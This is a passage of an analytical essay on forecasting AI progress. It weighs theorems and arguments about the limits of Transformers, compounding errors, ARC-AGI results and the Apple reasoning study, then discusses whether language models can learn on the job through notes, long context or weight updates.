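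Occam's razor, the preference for simple hypotheses, is the usual answer to the theorem. According to *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011), choosing the simplest theory that fits the examples provably works if the world has some structure. This doesn't imply that the simplest method is the most likely to work, because the theory and the procedure that finds it can differ in complexity. A program that stores every example and copies the answer of the nearest one takes a few lines to write, but its "theory" is as long as the dataset. An elaborate program that searches through millions of equations might return a theory as short as *F* = *ma*.

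The hypothesis that a crude method will work is no simpler than the hypothesis that it won't, so choosing between them takes evidence about the task and about how similar attempts have gone, including unpublished ones.

### A checklist

A crude approach deserves more probability the more of these conditions a task meets:

- Data is plentiful or feedback is cheap. A program that checks answers can make up for a shortage of examples, as it did in DeepSeek's training on mathematics. If each example takes a laboratory experiment, built-in knowledge is worth much more.
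- The objective matches the goal. More compute improves whatever the training rewards. Winning at Go was the goal itself, whereas a BLEU score only stands in for good translation.
- Compute is still growing, and will grow for long enough. A forecaster should estimate where the curves cross and how many years away that is. If the budget is fixed, as for a chess program that has to run on a phone, a crossing beyond that budget is irrelevant.
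- The failures shrink with scale. It helps to sort errors by type and count each type at several model sizes, because the average can improve while one type stays the same. A translator that ignores word order will mix up who did what to whom, whatever its size.
- Errors are cheap. If an error rate falls with an exponent of 0.10, cutting it from one in ten to one in a thousand takes 10^20 times as much compute. That may not matter for code that has to pass tests before anyone uses it. Where nothing catches the remaining errors, engineering that removes them can be necessary even if the crude method has the better average.

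## How reliable are arguments that a method cannot work?

A crude method can fail at a task that meets every condition on that list, if the method lacks something the task requires. Structural arguments are meant to show this in advance. Some are theorems about a mathematical model of the method. Others are claims that small errors multiply until long outputs fail, that the training data lacks necessary information, or that the system lacks a necessary part. These types of argument go wrong in different ways.

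### Theorems

In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a book of proofs about an early kind of neural network. A perceptron multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and answers yes if the total is high enough. Suppose it has to answer yes when exactly one of two pixels is black. Write 1 for a black pixel and 0 for a white one, and let the perceptron answer yes when *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + *b* > 0. The four possible pictures give four requirements:

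- neither pixel black: *b* ≤ 0
- only the first black: *w*₁ + *b* > 0
- only the second black: *w*₂ + *b* > 0
- both black: *w*₁ + *w*₂ + *b* ≤ 0

Adding the two middle lines gives *w*₁ + *w*₂ + 2*b* > 0. Adding the other two gives *w*₁ + *w*₂ + 2*b* ≤ 0. No weights can satisfy both, however much data or compute the perceptron gets. Minsky and Papert proved more generally that a perceptron whose inputs come from detectors on a picture can't determine whether the number of black pixels is odd or even unless at least one detector covers the whole picture.

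The proof is still correct, but it doesn't cover a network with a layer between input and output. One middle unit can detect that at least one pixel is black and another that both are, and the output unit subtracts the second signal from the first. Researchers knew this in 1969 but had no good way to train the middle layer. Minsky and Papert also judged, by intuition rather than proof, that adding layers would lead nowhere. In 1986 David Rumelhart and colleagues trained such networks successfully and called that pessimism misplaced. Only the intuitive judgement turned out to be wrong, though people often tell the story as if the theorem had failed.

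Newer theorems concern the Transformer. It has a fixed number of layers, so it does a fixed number of rounds of processing before it produces a token, however long the input. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who then led AI research at Meta, made this one of his objections to language models. In his lecture slides *Objective-Driven AI* (2024), he argues that the models have weak representational power because the number of computational steps between input and output is constant.

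One problem this seems to rule out is tracking a ball hidden under one of five cups while someone reads out a list of shuffles. A person would follow the ball one shuffle at a time. It is faster to combine the shuffles in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, which takes about log₂ *n* rounds for *n* shuffles. But a Transformer has a fixed number of layers, so for a long enough list this method needs more rounds than the Transformer has layers. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) explain in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* that a Transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems in TC⁰, the class of problems that a circuit of fixed depth can solve using AND, OR, NOT and majority-vote gates. Theorists widely believe that the cups problem lies outside that class.

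A chain of thought changes the result, because the model reads each token it has written before it writes the next. It can write down where the ball is after every shuffle. Merrill and Sabharwal worked out how much this helps:

| Length of the chain of thought, for an input of *n* tokens | What the Transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| Proportional to log *n* | Little or nothing more |
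| Proportional to *n* | Anything a finite-state machine can, including the cups |
| Any fixed power of *n* | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, tested the idea by training small Transformers on four tasks. Theorists think three of these tasks require many sequential steps. Without a chain of thought, the networks needed many layers to learn those three or couldn't learn them at all, but with one, they needed only a few layers. So LeCun's objection is correct for a single token but not for an answer thousands of tokens long.

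People who quote these theorems also tend to leave out their conditions. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) points out that nobody has proved that TC⁰ is smaller than the class of all problems solvable in polynomial time. If the two were equal, much of the supposed limit would disappear. The results also depend on small modelling choices. One well-known proof shows that a Transformer can't tell odd from even, a task the perceptron also failed, but it covers only models whose attention picks out a single position. Li and colleagues found that one layer of ordinary attention was enough in practice.

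The theorems are also about inputs of unlimited length. An 80-layer model that used two layers for each round of pairing could in principle follow about a trillion shuffles (2^40), so the limit would hardly matter for any list a person would read out. But a network may never learn to do a computation it is capable of, as He and colleagues found with their 34-layer image network.

Some limits remain with a chain of thought. *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran, 2026) proves that for any reasonable number of steps at least as large as the input length, allowing slightly more steps makes more problems solvable. The proof doesn't depend on an unproved assumption about TC⁰. *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (2024) gives a lower bound on the number of steps a single-layer Transformer needs to apply a long series of functions one after another. The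 bound grows with the square root of the number of possible inputs to each function, so it doubles when that number quadruples. Limits like these mean that a method needs more steps, but they don't rule it out.

### Compounding errors

LeCun's best-known argument is a formula. Let *e* be the chance that any given token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. The chance that an answer of *n* tokens is correct is then

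*P* = (1 − *e*)^*n*

With *e* = 0.01 and *n* = 1,000, *P* is about 0.004%. His slides say that this is "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra and questions two assumptions, that errors are independent and that the model can't recover from them. According to Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, LeCun himself granted in a 2024 interview that independence is a strong assumption. Recovery matters more. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) has a formula for a model that revises its answer repeatedly, and the same formula works for a chain of steps:

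*P*ₜ = *P*ₜ₋₁ × *k* + (1 − *P*ₜ₋₁) × *r*

Here *P*ₜ is the chance of being right after step *t*, *k* is the chance that a correct state stays correct, and *r* is the chance that a wrong one gets repaired. If *r* is 0, this is LeCun's formula. If the error rate stays at 1% (*k* = 0.99) but the model has a 20% chance of repairing a wrong state at each step (*r* = 0.2), the chance of being right never falls below *r* / (1 − *k* + *r*) = 0.2 / 0.21, or about 95%, however long the chain.

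Repair can also lower accuracy. A model that spoils 20% of its correct answers and fixes 20% of its wrong ones in each round of revision eventually ends up at 50%, even if it started at 70%. Uncorrected errors may also cause more errors, because they stay in the text that the model reads. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) describes this with a simple model in which the failure rate grows by a constant factor at each step. If the rate starts at 0.1% and grows by 1% a step, it reaches about 2% by step 300. Nobody has fitted that model to data, so it only illustrates a possibility. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) also derives decay over long outputs, but notes that an occasional reliable outside check can reset the accumulated error. Tests provide this kind of check for a coding agent.

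Tokens also differ in importance. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) separates a few key tokens, where the model makes a real decision, from the rest. If only 50 of the 1,000 tokens carry the 1% risk of error and each of the others has a risk of one in 100,000, the chance of a correct answer is about 60%.

The 1% rate was an illustration, and data from reasoning models imply a much lower one. At 1% per token, half of all answers would go wrong within 69 tokens. DeepSeek's R1 wrote an average of 8,793 tokens on the contest problems described earlier and solved 61.8% of them. If LeCun's formula held, this result would imply about one fatal error per 18,000 tokens.

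Optimists use the same formula. *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux*, a 2024 forum essay, relays an argument from two AI researchers, Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken, that failures on long tasks are mostly a problem of reliability. A system that fails 5% of the time at each step completes 15 steps only 46% of the time, while one that fails 1% of the time completes them 86% of the time. If *e* keeps falling, the formula implies that models will handle increasingly long tasks.

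METR's measurements fit that reading better than LeCun's. The time horizon (the task length at which a model succeeds half the time) was about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. METR put it at about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and at 16 hours or more for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview that spring. Toby Ord argued in 2025 that a constant chance of failure per minute of human time fits METR's data fairly well, so LeCun was roughly right that success falls exponentially with task length. But at a constant rate, going from 3.5 minutes to 16 hours means the chance of failure per minute fell by a factor of more than 270, without the kind of redesign he had in mind.

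METR considers its estimates above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few tasks that long. Most of its tasks have clear goals that a program can check, and errors are easiest to notice in such tasks. The estimates are also based on a 50% success rate, which is far too low for work that nobody reviews.

PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* reports that LeCun was still presenting the argument in September 2025. More recently he has put more weight on what language models lack. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he calls them a dead end and left Meta to build "world models" at his own company, AMI. He defines a world model as a system that predicts the next state of the world from its current state and an imagined action, so that it can be used for planning (Brown University, 2026). In a talk in Paris on 16 September 2026, he said that language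 models are very limited and not a viable path to human-like intelligence (Alliancy, *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine*). This position doesn't depend on the formula, so the METR data don't refute it. They do count against the version in his 2024 slides, which listed reasoning, planning, mathematics and tool use among the things such models aren't good for.

### Missing information

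In their 2020 paper *Climbing towards NLU*, the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only on the form of language can't learn its meaning. They imagined two English speakers stranded on separate islands who send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it learns the patterns in the messages so well that it cuts the cable and impersonates one of the speakers. It handles small talk well, but then the other speaker writes that a bear is attacking and asks how to use some sticks for defence. The octopus has no idea what a bear or a stick is, so it can't give useful advice.

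Bender and Koller showed that GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, gave useless replies to the bear message and did poorly on simple arithmetic such as "Three plus five equals". *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* reports that as late as 2020 some people in the field argued that no pure language model would ever complete that sentence correctly. That same year, OpenAI described GPT-3, which added two-digit numbers with 100% accuracy after seeing a few examples, and later models give sensible advice about bears.

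The octopus failed partly because it saw only the chat of two people who had no reason to explain bears to each other. A language model is trained on field guides, accounts of bear attacks, physics textbooks and computer programs printed next to their output. What people wrote in these texts depended on how the world is, so the texts contain a great deal of information about it.

A stricter test is whether two different situations would produce exactly the same data. The word tally from the translation example fails this test because it doesn't record who bit whom. The octopus might fail it on questions about bears after hearing only a few months of small talk. A model that has read most of the web would fail it on far fewer things, such as events after its training ended. LeCun's slides list recent events among the weaknesses of language models, but giving the model a search engine supplies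 the missing information.

Bender and Koller could reply that their claim was about understanding, which correct answers don't prove. They also allowed that a system could learn meaning if its training connected words to something outside language, and many current models train on images and act on computers. Their main argument may therefore hold, but their prediction about the bear and the sum, which was the useful part for a forecaster, failed within months.

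LeCun makes a quantitative version of this argument. He estimates that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours and has received about 20 million bytes a second through the optic nerves, for a total of 1.1 × 10^15 bytes. That is more than 50 times the 2 × 10^13 bytes of text used to train a large model. But a byte of video is less informative than a byte of text, since most of what the eye sees is nearly the same as a moment earlier. Children who are blind from birth learn to speak and reason without any of this data, which suggests that the amount of visual data isn't what matters.

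### Missing components

François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI puzzles in 2019, argued that scaling up pretraining wouldn't solve them. In his account, a language model stores a huge number of patterns and applies the one that best fits the problem. Each ARC-AGI puzzle follows a new rule, so the model has no stored pattern to apply. He thought models lacked a way to assemble a new procedure during the test. In June 2024 he and Mike Knoop offered a prize for a system that could solve 85% of a hidden set of puzzles within a compute limit.

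These are scores on ARC-AGI-1 as ARC Prize, the organisation behind the contest, has reported them:

| Model | Released or announced | Trained to reason at length? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | No | 0% |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | No | 5% |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | No | about 10% |
| o1 | December 2024 | Yes | about 32% |
| o3, preview version | December 2024 | Yes | 75.7%, or 87.5% with 172 times the compute |
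| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | Yes | 98% |

The first three rows support Chollet. By his estimate, pretraining had grown by a factor of about 50,000 by the time of GPT-4.5, while scores had risen by ten points. The other rows show how quickly an addition to pretraining removed the obstacle. OpenAI trained o3 with reinforcement learning to write long chains of thought, and previewed it six months after the prize. Someone who accepted Chollet's argument about pretraining, and concluded from it that ARC-AGI would remain unsolved for many years, would have been badly wrong about the timing even though the argument was right.

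*LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* shows how such an argument affected one careful forecaster. In mid-2024 its author gave language models on their own only a 10% chance of reaching 85% before hybrid systems did, but gave the next generation of models a 60% chance of reaching 85% with the help of Python and a loop. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had already built one such hybrid. He had GPT-4o write thousands of small programs for each puzzle, kept those that worked on the examples, and reached 50% on a public set. After o1 appeared, the essay's author added a note saying the results should shift opinion significantly towards language models being capable of general reasoning. The high-compute run of o3 then passed 85% without program search, although it broke the contest's limit on compute and so couldn't win.

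In December 2024 Chollet publicly changed his mind, calling o3 a genuine breakthrough and writing that it could adapt to tasks it hadn't seen before, which earlier GPT models couldn't. He also said it wasn't a general intelligence and predicted that it would score below 30% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. He was right again in the short run. In spring 2025 the released version of o3 scored about 3% on that test at medium effort, and models without reasoning training scored close to zero. But by February 2026 Gemini 3.1 Pro had reached 77%. Scores on the interactive games of ARC-AGI-3 have since risen too.

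A component that a method lacks may not have to be built as a separate part. *≤10-year Timelines Remain Unlikely Despite DeepSeek and o3*, an essay from early 2025, argues that people have one process that produces thoughts and another that assesses them, and that language models have only the first. It concedes that a model can in principle do without the second by writing down each step and checking it. R1-Zero had already begun to do this without a part designed for it. The essay estimated, while admitting that the numbers were made up, that the best models could manage about four dependent steps, and it expected progress from there to take more than a decade. Later that year, general models earned gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad with proofs much longer than four steps. The essay's doubts about research with sparse feedback are harder to test. People similarly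 argue that models cannot learn after training, because their weights stay fixed during use.

### "The Illusion of Thinking"

Some people support a structural argument with an experiment. In June 2025 researchers at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which tested reasoning models on puzzles of adjustable difficulty. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs between three pegs, one at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With *d* discs the shortest solution takes 2^*d* − 1 moves, so 10 discs take 1,023. The models did well on small puzzles, but their accuracy fell to zero on larger ones. As the puzzles neared the size at which the models failed, the models also wrote less reasoning, although they had room for more. Giving them the correct procedure hardly helped. The Apple team took this as a sign of fundamental limits in how the models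 reason.

In a reply that listed the model Claude Opus as a co-author, Alex Lawsen made two main objections. First, the models weren't allowed to produce enough text to write out every move for a 15-disc puzzle, though they could easily write a short program that prints the solution. Second, some of the study's river-crossing puzzles had no solution, and the models got zero for not solving them. Lawsen later said he had written the reply partly as a joke and that it contained mistakes.

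The limit on text doesn't explain all the failures, because the models were already failing at sizes where the solution would have fitted. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) re-ran the tests and found that models still struggled with the Tower of Hanoi at about eight discs, but could solve very large river-crossing puzzles once the impossible ones were removed. So Apple's Tower of Hanoi result partly held up, but its river-crossing result came from an error in the test.

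Compounding error probably accounts for some of the Hanoi failures. A model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time would complete 1,023 moves only 36% of the time. In November 2025, *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* described a way to reduce such errors. The system asked a small model for one move at a time, had it answer repeatedly, and accepted a move once it led the alternatives by enough votes. It completed a 20-disc puzzle, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without an error. If each answer is wrong 1% of the time, independently, the majority of three votes is wrong about 0.03% of the time, which raises the chance of completing 1,000 steps from 0.004% to 74%. With five votes, the chance is 99%.

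The result shows that a model's failure to produce one long answer unaided is weak evidence about what the same model can do with a simple check added. The system's designers supplied the strategy for the puzzle and split the task into single moves, so whether a model would work out either on its own remains untested here.

### A limit that has held

Models still need far more data than people to learn comparable skills. LeCun calculates that a person reading eight hours a day would need 170,000 years to get through the text used to train a large model of 2024. DeepSeek's base model trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, or roughly 11 trillion words. A child hears perhaps 100 million words by age 13, so the model trained on about 100,000 times as many. LeCun also notes that a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, while companies that build self-driving cars have used millions of miles of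 driving.

The comparison isn't entirely fair, because a child also has eyes, hands and whatever evolution built into the brain, and a trained model can pick up a new format or a simple rule from a few examples in its prompt. Even optimists accept that the gap is large, as Amodei did in February 2026, but they dispute how much it matters. So far, developers have mostly been able to collect or generate the extra data, so the inefficiency has made training more expensive but hasn't stopped it from working. It could make training fail where data is scarce and nobody can generate more, as with a rare disease or the habits of one workplace.

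### How much weight to give each type

A theorem deserves almost complete confidence about the object it covers, and a strict argument from missing information deserves nearly as much. But the method people end up using is often slightly different from the one the argument covers. A forecaster should therefore look for the smallest change that would make the argument inapplicable and find out whether anyone is already trying it. For the Transformer theorems, the change was to let the model write before answering, and researchers were doing that before theorists had worked out its effects. An argument should count for much more if the only way around it is an invention nobody has sketched.

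Arguments from compounding error are best treated as claims about measurable quantities. Their conclusions depend much more on the failure rate, the chance of repair and how fast both are changing than on the formula. Arguments from a missing component deserve the least weight as predictions that something won't happen. They can be good guides to what has to be added, as Chollet's was, but they don't show when it will be found. Finding a practical addition took 17 years for the perceptron. For ARC-AGI it took five years from Chollet's first paper, or six months from the prize that drew wide attention to it.

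These examples are all famous, most of them because somebody turned out to be wrong. *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* notes that people repeatedly say language models can never do something and the next version does it, and suggests being sceptical of such claims by default. That is reasonable for claims about a specific task that models have nearly mastered, but such reversals overstate how often structural arguments fail in general. Suppose 70 out of 100 structural arguments are correct, and people remember 10% of the correct ones and 60% of the mistaken ones. They will remember 7 correct arguments and 18 mistaken ones, so 72% of the famous cases will be failures although only 30% of the arguments were wrong.

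Correct arguments that a method cannot work go unnoticed because people act on them. Nobody tries to build a translator from word counts. A model couldn't learn through DeepSeek's group update from questions it always got wrong, so engineers skipped those questions. Neither case became a public controversy, and nobody has counted similar cases.

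## Can language models learn on the job without a new method?

Language models lack continual learning, which is the ability to learn from experience after training has ended and retain what they learn. Developers fix a model's weights before releasing it, so it doesn't become much more useful over its first year in a job the way an employee usually does. *Teaching AI to learn*, an article on the news site Transformer, notes that telling a chatbot it did well has no effect on its weights, and that many researchers see this limitation as a major obstacle to general-purpose AI.

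The crude way to get a language model to learn on the job is to keep the model as it is and add notes, a longer context window and occasional retraining. In March 2026 Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, published a structural argument that notes and context can't be enough. Dozens of readers replied, and the dispute is unresolved.

### Byrnes's argument

Byrnes starts from systems that clearly keep learning, such as AlphaZero, the human brain and the Deep Q-network, a 2013 program that learned to play Atari games. Each has one rule for choosing the next action and another for permanently changing its connections. They get better the longer they run, and they find strategies that nobody showed them.

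He thinks people who discuss language models often have something weaker in mind, such as not losing track of information. He argues that no set of notes would let a 15-year-old skip the 20 years it takes to become a world expert, and that no context window would turn GPT-2 into GPT-5.

His main argument has four steps:

1. A Transformer watches a Deep Q-network learn the Atari game Breakout over a million rounds, starting from random play, and trains to predict each move.
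2. The researchers freeze the Transformer's weights and let it play on by predicting one move after another.
3. To keep improving as the Deep Q-network would, the Transformer has to reproduce the effect of millions of weight changes using only its activations, the temporary numbers it computes from its input.
4. With unlimited compute, a learner that considered every possible program would find the Deep Q-network's own learning rule. Real training can only find the closest match among the things a Transformer with fixed weights computes, and Byrnes doubts that any of these behaves like a different learning algorithm over millions of steps.

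He concludes that the only practical way to get the result of millions of learning steps is to carry them out, changing the weights. A system that does this runs the learning algorithm rather than imitating it.

Byrnes accepts that activations can imitate a few weight changes, so a model with frozen weights might match what a group of brilliant people could do in one minute. He doesn't think it could match what they would do over a century in a sealed building, where they would create new fields of science.

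### The linear algebra experiment

Suppose a company removes linear algebra, and everything that depends on it, from its training data and trains a new model on the rest. It then puts linear algebra textbooks in the model's context window and asks hard questions that the books don't answer directly. Byrnes strongly predicts that the model would fail, though nobody has tried this experiment.

His reason is that the concepts depend on one another. An eigenvector is a vector that a matrix stretches or shrinks but keeps on the same line. A reader who doesn't know what a matrix does to a vector can't understand that definition. The model has a single pass through its layers to understand such a sentence well enough to write one useful token. Information moves only from earlier layers to later ones, so what layer 7 worked out at word 12 can't reach layer 4 at word 72. Each concept that builds on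 another therefore uses up some of the layers.

How serious this is depends on how many layers a model needs to build each concept on the one before, which nobody has measured. Suppose the model has 80 layers and eigenvectors come at the end of a chain of ten concepts. The chain fits if each concept takes five layers, for a total of 50, but not if each takes ten, for a total of 100. Byrnes is confident that linear algebra doesn't fit, but he hasn't shown it.

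He also offers indirect evidence. AI companies spend billions of dollars a year on training data, people doing very original work report that models fall back on familiar ideas, and models tend to do worse in unusual private codebases. This evidence fits his view, but also the milder view that models learn less efficiently from context than from training.

### Can notes do the work of changed weights?

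The most detailed reply came from a commenter named Alex, who pointed out that a model's writing carries information from its last layer back to its first. A model could work out what a matrix is, write down a clear explanation, and read it on the next pass. Its early layers would turn the explanation into activations that the model can use when processing later words, and those stored activations would serve the same purpose as updated weights. Transformers also avoid the limits in the fixed-depth theorems by writing output and reading it back.

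Byrnes answered that the model's notes are just more textbook material. The books already explain that a matrix represents a linear transformation, and the model reads its own explanation with the same frozen weights. A human student can use her notes because studying has changed her brain. If she could send them to herself before the course, they would help her about as much as another textbook she hadn't read. Byrnes claims that no text could explain eigenvectors in one pass to a model that had never seen linear algebra.

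Alex agreed that this claim, if true, would settle the question for linear algebra, but doubted it. Reinforcement learning might teach a model to write explanations suited to its own early layers, to try several, and to notice when one isn't helping. Alex thought it hard to rule out every such mechanism, but conceded that current models are bad at this, that pretraining may not produce the skill, and that reinforcement learning is an inefficient way to get it. By the end of the exchange, Alex found the idea a little less plausible.

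Notes can become extremely long if they explain a new concept only in words the model already knows. If each concept builds on three simpler ones and the chain is ten deep, spelling out the last concept could take 3^10 = 59,049 basic terms. Using the new words keeps the note short, but only helps a reader who has absorbed them. Changing the model's weights avoids this problem by making a new word as easy to process as an old one. Notes would have to rely on shortcuts, such as a good analogy, and nobody knows how often a short enough one exists.

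However, Byrnes hasn't proved his claim, which covers every possible text. A Transformer could in principle run a learning algorithm if it wrote out enough steps. Byrnes accepts this, but says that a model could emulate a computer without understanding what the computer was doing, and that such emulation isn't realistic in practice. His argument is therefore a prediction about what training will find, and deserves less confidence than a theorem.

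The discussion produced little experimental evidence. One commenter cited a paper in which a network trained on records of another system's learning improved faster than that system had. Byrnes replied that the records had probably included the other system's later, better play, so the network could have copied a winning strategy without learning how to learn. The commenter looked at the graph again and agreed that it didn't show what he had claimed.

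Another commenter trained a small recurrent network, an LSTM, to imitate a standard rule for choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts. The training runs lasted 50 turns, and the network reportedly kept learning up to turn 100. But following that rule only requires tracking a count and an average for each machine, which is much simpler than imitating millions of weight changes.

### Which claim does the argument support?

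Three claims run together in this dispute:

- A model can't acquire this kind of learning by imitating a learner.
- A Transformer with fixed weights can't do it at run time, however its developers trained it.
- No simple modification of current systems can do it.

Byrnes wrote mainly about the first, but his reasoning about layers is about the second. One reader made this explicit by noting that a Transformer with *D* layers can do at most roughly *D* steps of gradient descent in one pass, however long its context. Training by reward wouldn't change that limit. In the discussion, Byrnes agreed that he holds the broader claim too.

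The third claim doesn't follow. Suppose a model turns its experiences into training examples, and an ordinary program uses them to update the model's weights every night. This is continual learning by Byrnes's own standard, because the weights change. He separately believes that such a loop wouldn't let language models invent useful new concepts and absorb them. When a reader cited a recent system that seemed to learn mathematics this way, he objected that it relied on Lean to check its proofs, while people did mathematics for centuries without a proof checker, and he concluded, "Time will tell!" The argument about frozen weights doesn't support this further belief, and anyone who uses it to reject all simple additions is overextending it.

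Small changes to the network are harder to judge. One reader who found Byrnes convincing asked about letting the first layer read the last layer's output from the previous word, a single addition that would remove the one-way limit. Byrnes accepts that a recurrent network with a billion numbers in its memory could in principle imitate a billion changing weights, but he strongly doubts that training would produce such a network or that it would run on a reasonable amount of compute.

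### Do most jobs need this much learning?

Alex also argued that automating AI research may require little new learning, because models already know statistics, programming and machine learning, and many easy improvements remain for someone who knows those subjects well.

Byrnes doesn't count completing an eight-hour programming task as learning. He thinks a person who had read two billion lines of code, which would take about a century of reading day and night, could do such tasks by recombining familiar things. He was answering a reader who worried that, ten years ago, the same argument would have ruled out a frozen network doing eight hours of expert work. His answer defends the argument but makes it less useful for forecasting. If models can do some tasks without the learning that people would need, a forecaster has to know in advance which tasks do require models to learn, and Byrnes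 gives only extreme examples, such as founding a new science.

Dario Amodei thinks broad training plus a long context may be enough for models to learn on the job. He told Patel in February 2026 that trained models are very good at learning within a context of a million tokens, and that the only obstacle to longer contexts is the cost of running them. He places learning in context between a person's short-term and long-term learning, and pretraining between human learning and evolution.

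A million tokens is about 750,000 words. At 250 words a minute for eight hours a day, a person would read that in a little over six days, so an employee's first year would fill the context window many times over. The model would have to choose what to keep, which is again the problem of writing good notes.

Patel doubts that current models learn this way, partly because companies still build practice environments for particular office software. In June 2025 he gave 2032 as his median date for AI that learns any white-collar job as easily as a person does. His example was a video editor who, after six months, understands Patel's preferences and what works for his audience. A rule about captions can go in a file, but a sense of when a conversation starts to drag is much harder to write down. Patel's doubts are more convincing than Amodei's optimism about that second kind of knowledge.

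Other forecasts vary widely. In October 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, listed continual learning among the problems he thought would take about a decade to work through. Two months later Sholto Douglas of Anthropic said somebody would probably solve it in a satisfying way in 2026. In an informal survey of AI safety researchers, five of the seven who answered gave less than a 50% chance that agents with this ability would be widespread within three years.

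### Notes and memory files

The simplest addition is a text file of notes that the model reads at the start of each job and updates at the end. *Prosaic Continual Learning*, an essay arguing for this approach, says it already works fairly well in its author's software projects. The main weakness is that models aren't good at writing or using the notes. To write them, a model has to work out what it knows that a fresh copy doesn't, decide what will matter later, and put it in very few words.

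It proposes a small change to reinforcement learning. The model does one task, writes notes, and then does a second task with only the notes to help it. The reward depends on success at both tasks, so training favours useful notes. This is a crude approach with one addition, and it is close to the training Alex had in mind.

Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 looked through his earlier projects without being asked about them. It found a problem he had run into with a dataset two months before and planned around it. Ball concluded that much on-the-job learning needs no breakthrough. In his example, though, the model retrieved a fact and applied skills it already had, which Byrnes would call keeping track of information. Ball's experience may also be unusual, since most models that Fan and colleagues tested almost never retrieved stored material.

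### Changing the weights

Retraining on new experience used to cause "catastrophic forgetting", in which a network loses old abilities as it learns a new task. The blog post *What are the real problems of continual learning?* argues that scale has already eased this a great deal. Larger networks forget less, and pretrained networks forget less than those trained from scratch. Developers now train language models in several stages on very different material, which wouldn't work if each stage erased what the model had learned in the one before. Researchers had expected to need special methods to prevent forgetting, and spent years designing them and testing them on small networks, but much of the improvement came from scale.

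According to the same post, the harder problem is cumulative learning. A mathematician who has learned hundreds of concepts learns the next one faster, and may understand the old ones better afterwards. Language models don't do this as reliably as the scale of their training would suggest. The post leaves open whether combining notes, retrieval and retraining will be enough, or whether a future system will need to remove the sharp boundary between learning from context and learning in the weights. It also argues that continual learning isn't obviously necessary for any particular goal, since language models seem to have produced new mathematical insights without it.

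Constantly retraining a model has practical drawbacks. Updating it separately for every customer is expensive, and many companies won't let their private data into a shared model. Transformer adds that if every piece of feedback changed the weights, malicious users could easily teach the model to be racist.

*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* nevertheless argues that updating a model's weights as it learns may be worth the trouble, because this could form new ideas, while in-context learning probably recombines ideas the model already has. No leading model could learn on the job by updating its weights when the essay appeared, but researchers have tried several fairly simple ways to make this possible.

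Hazy Research's *Cartridges* (2025) stores a long document in a small trained cache that a model can load when needed. Simply training the cache to predict the document's next word didn't work, but training it on questions and answers that the model generated about the document did. With this cache, the model answered as well as it did with the document in context, while using 38.6 times less memory.

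"Test-time training" goes further by updating some of the model's weights while it processes a text. NVIDIA reports that, with a context of 128,000 tokens, one version predicted text better than a standard Transformer and ran 2.7 times as fast. At 2 million tokens, it ran 35 times as fast. These are the company's own figures for models with only 3 billion parameters, and predicting a long text well is different from learning a new subject from it.

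Doc-to-LoRA, which the Japanese company Sakana AI published in February 2026, tries to skip the training. LoRA is a cheap way to adjust a model by leaving a matrix of weights *W* alone and adding the product of two thin matrices:

*W*′ = *W* + *B* × *A*

If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. If *B* has 8 columns and *A* has 8 rows, together they contain 65,536 weights, about 0.4% as many. Developers normally find *A* and *B* by fine-tuning. Sakana instead trained a second network that reads a document and produces them at once.

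A commenter offered Doc-to-LoRA as evidence against Byrnes, who called it a cool idea but not real continual learning. His objection about layers applies to it, because the second network also has a fixed number of layers and must predict in one pass where many steps of training would lead. But to the extent that its predictions are accurate, those steps didn't all have to happen one after another. The adjustment is also small. Another commenter suggested that one with as many parameters as the model itself might hold new abilities as well as new facts, but the examples they discussed don't test this.

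A July 2026 comparison of such methods found that none was best overall. Methods that distil experience into the weights accumulated knowledge steadily but had trouble replacing outdated facts. Compressing the context saved resources without making models much better at learning new tasks. Reinforcement learning during use handled changed facts best, but noisy rewards could disrupt it. These results support using different simple additions for different jobs. They don't show that any of these methods produces the open-ended learning that Byrnes describes.

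### Two kinds of belief in simplicity

In his 2025 essays *Foom & Doom*, Byrnes argues that general intelligence has a fairly simple core algorithm that the human brain uses and researchers haven't found yet. He expects somebody to write it as a learning algorithm with its own rules for updating weights. Sutton's objection to language models is similar in this respect.

Someone can therefore believe the eventual solution will be simple and still expect language models to fall short. Such a person disagrees with Amodei about whether researchers already have the simple method. The record of simple methods in AI does little to settle that question, because more compute can't improve a method nobody has found.

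### What would settle it?

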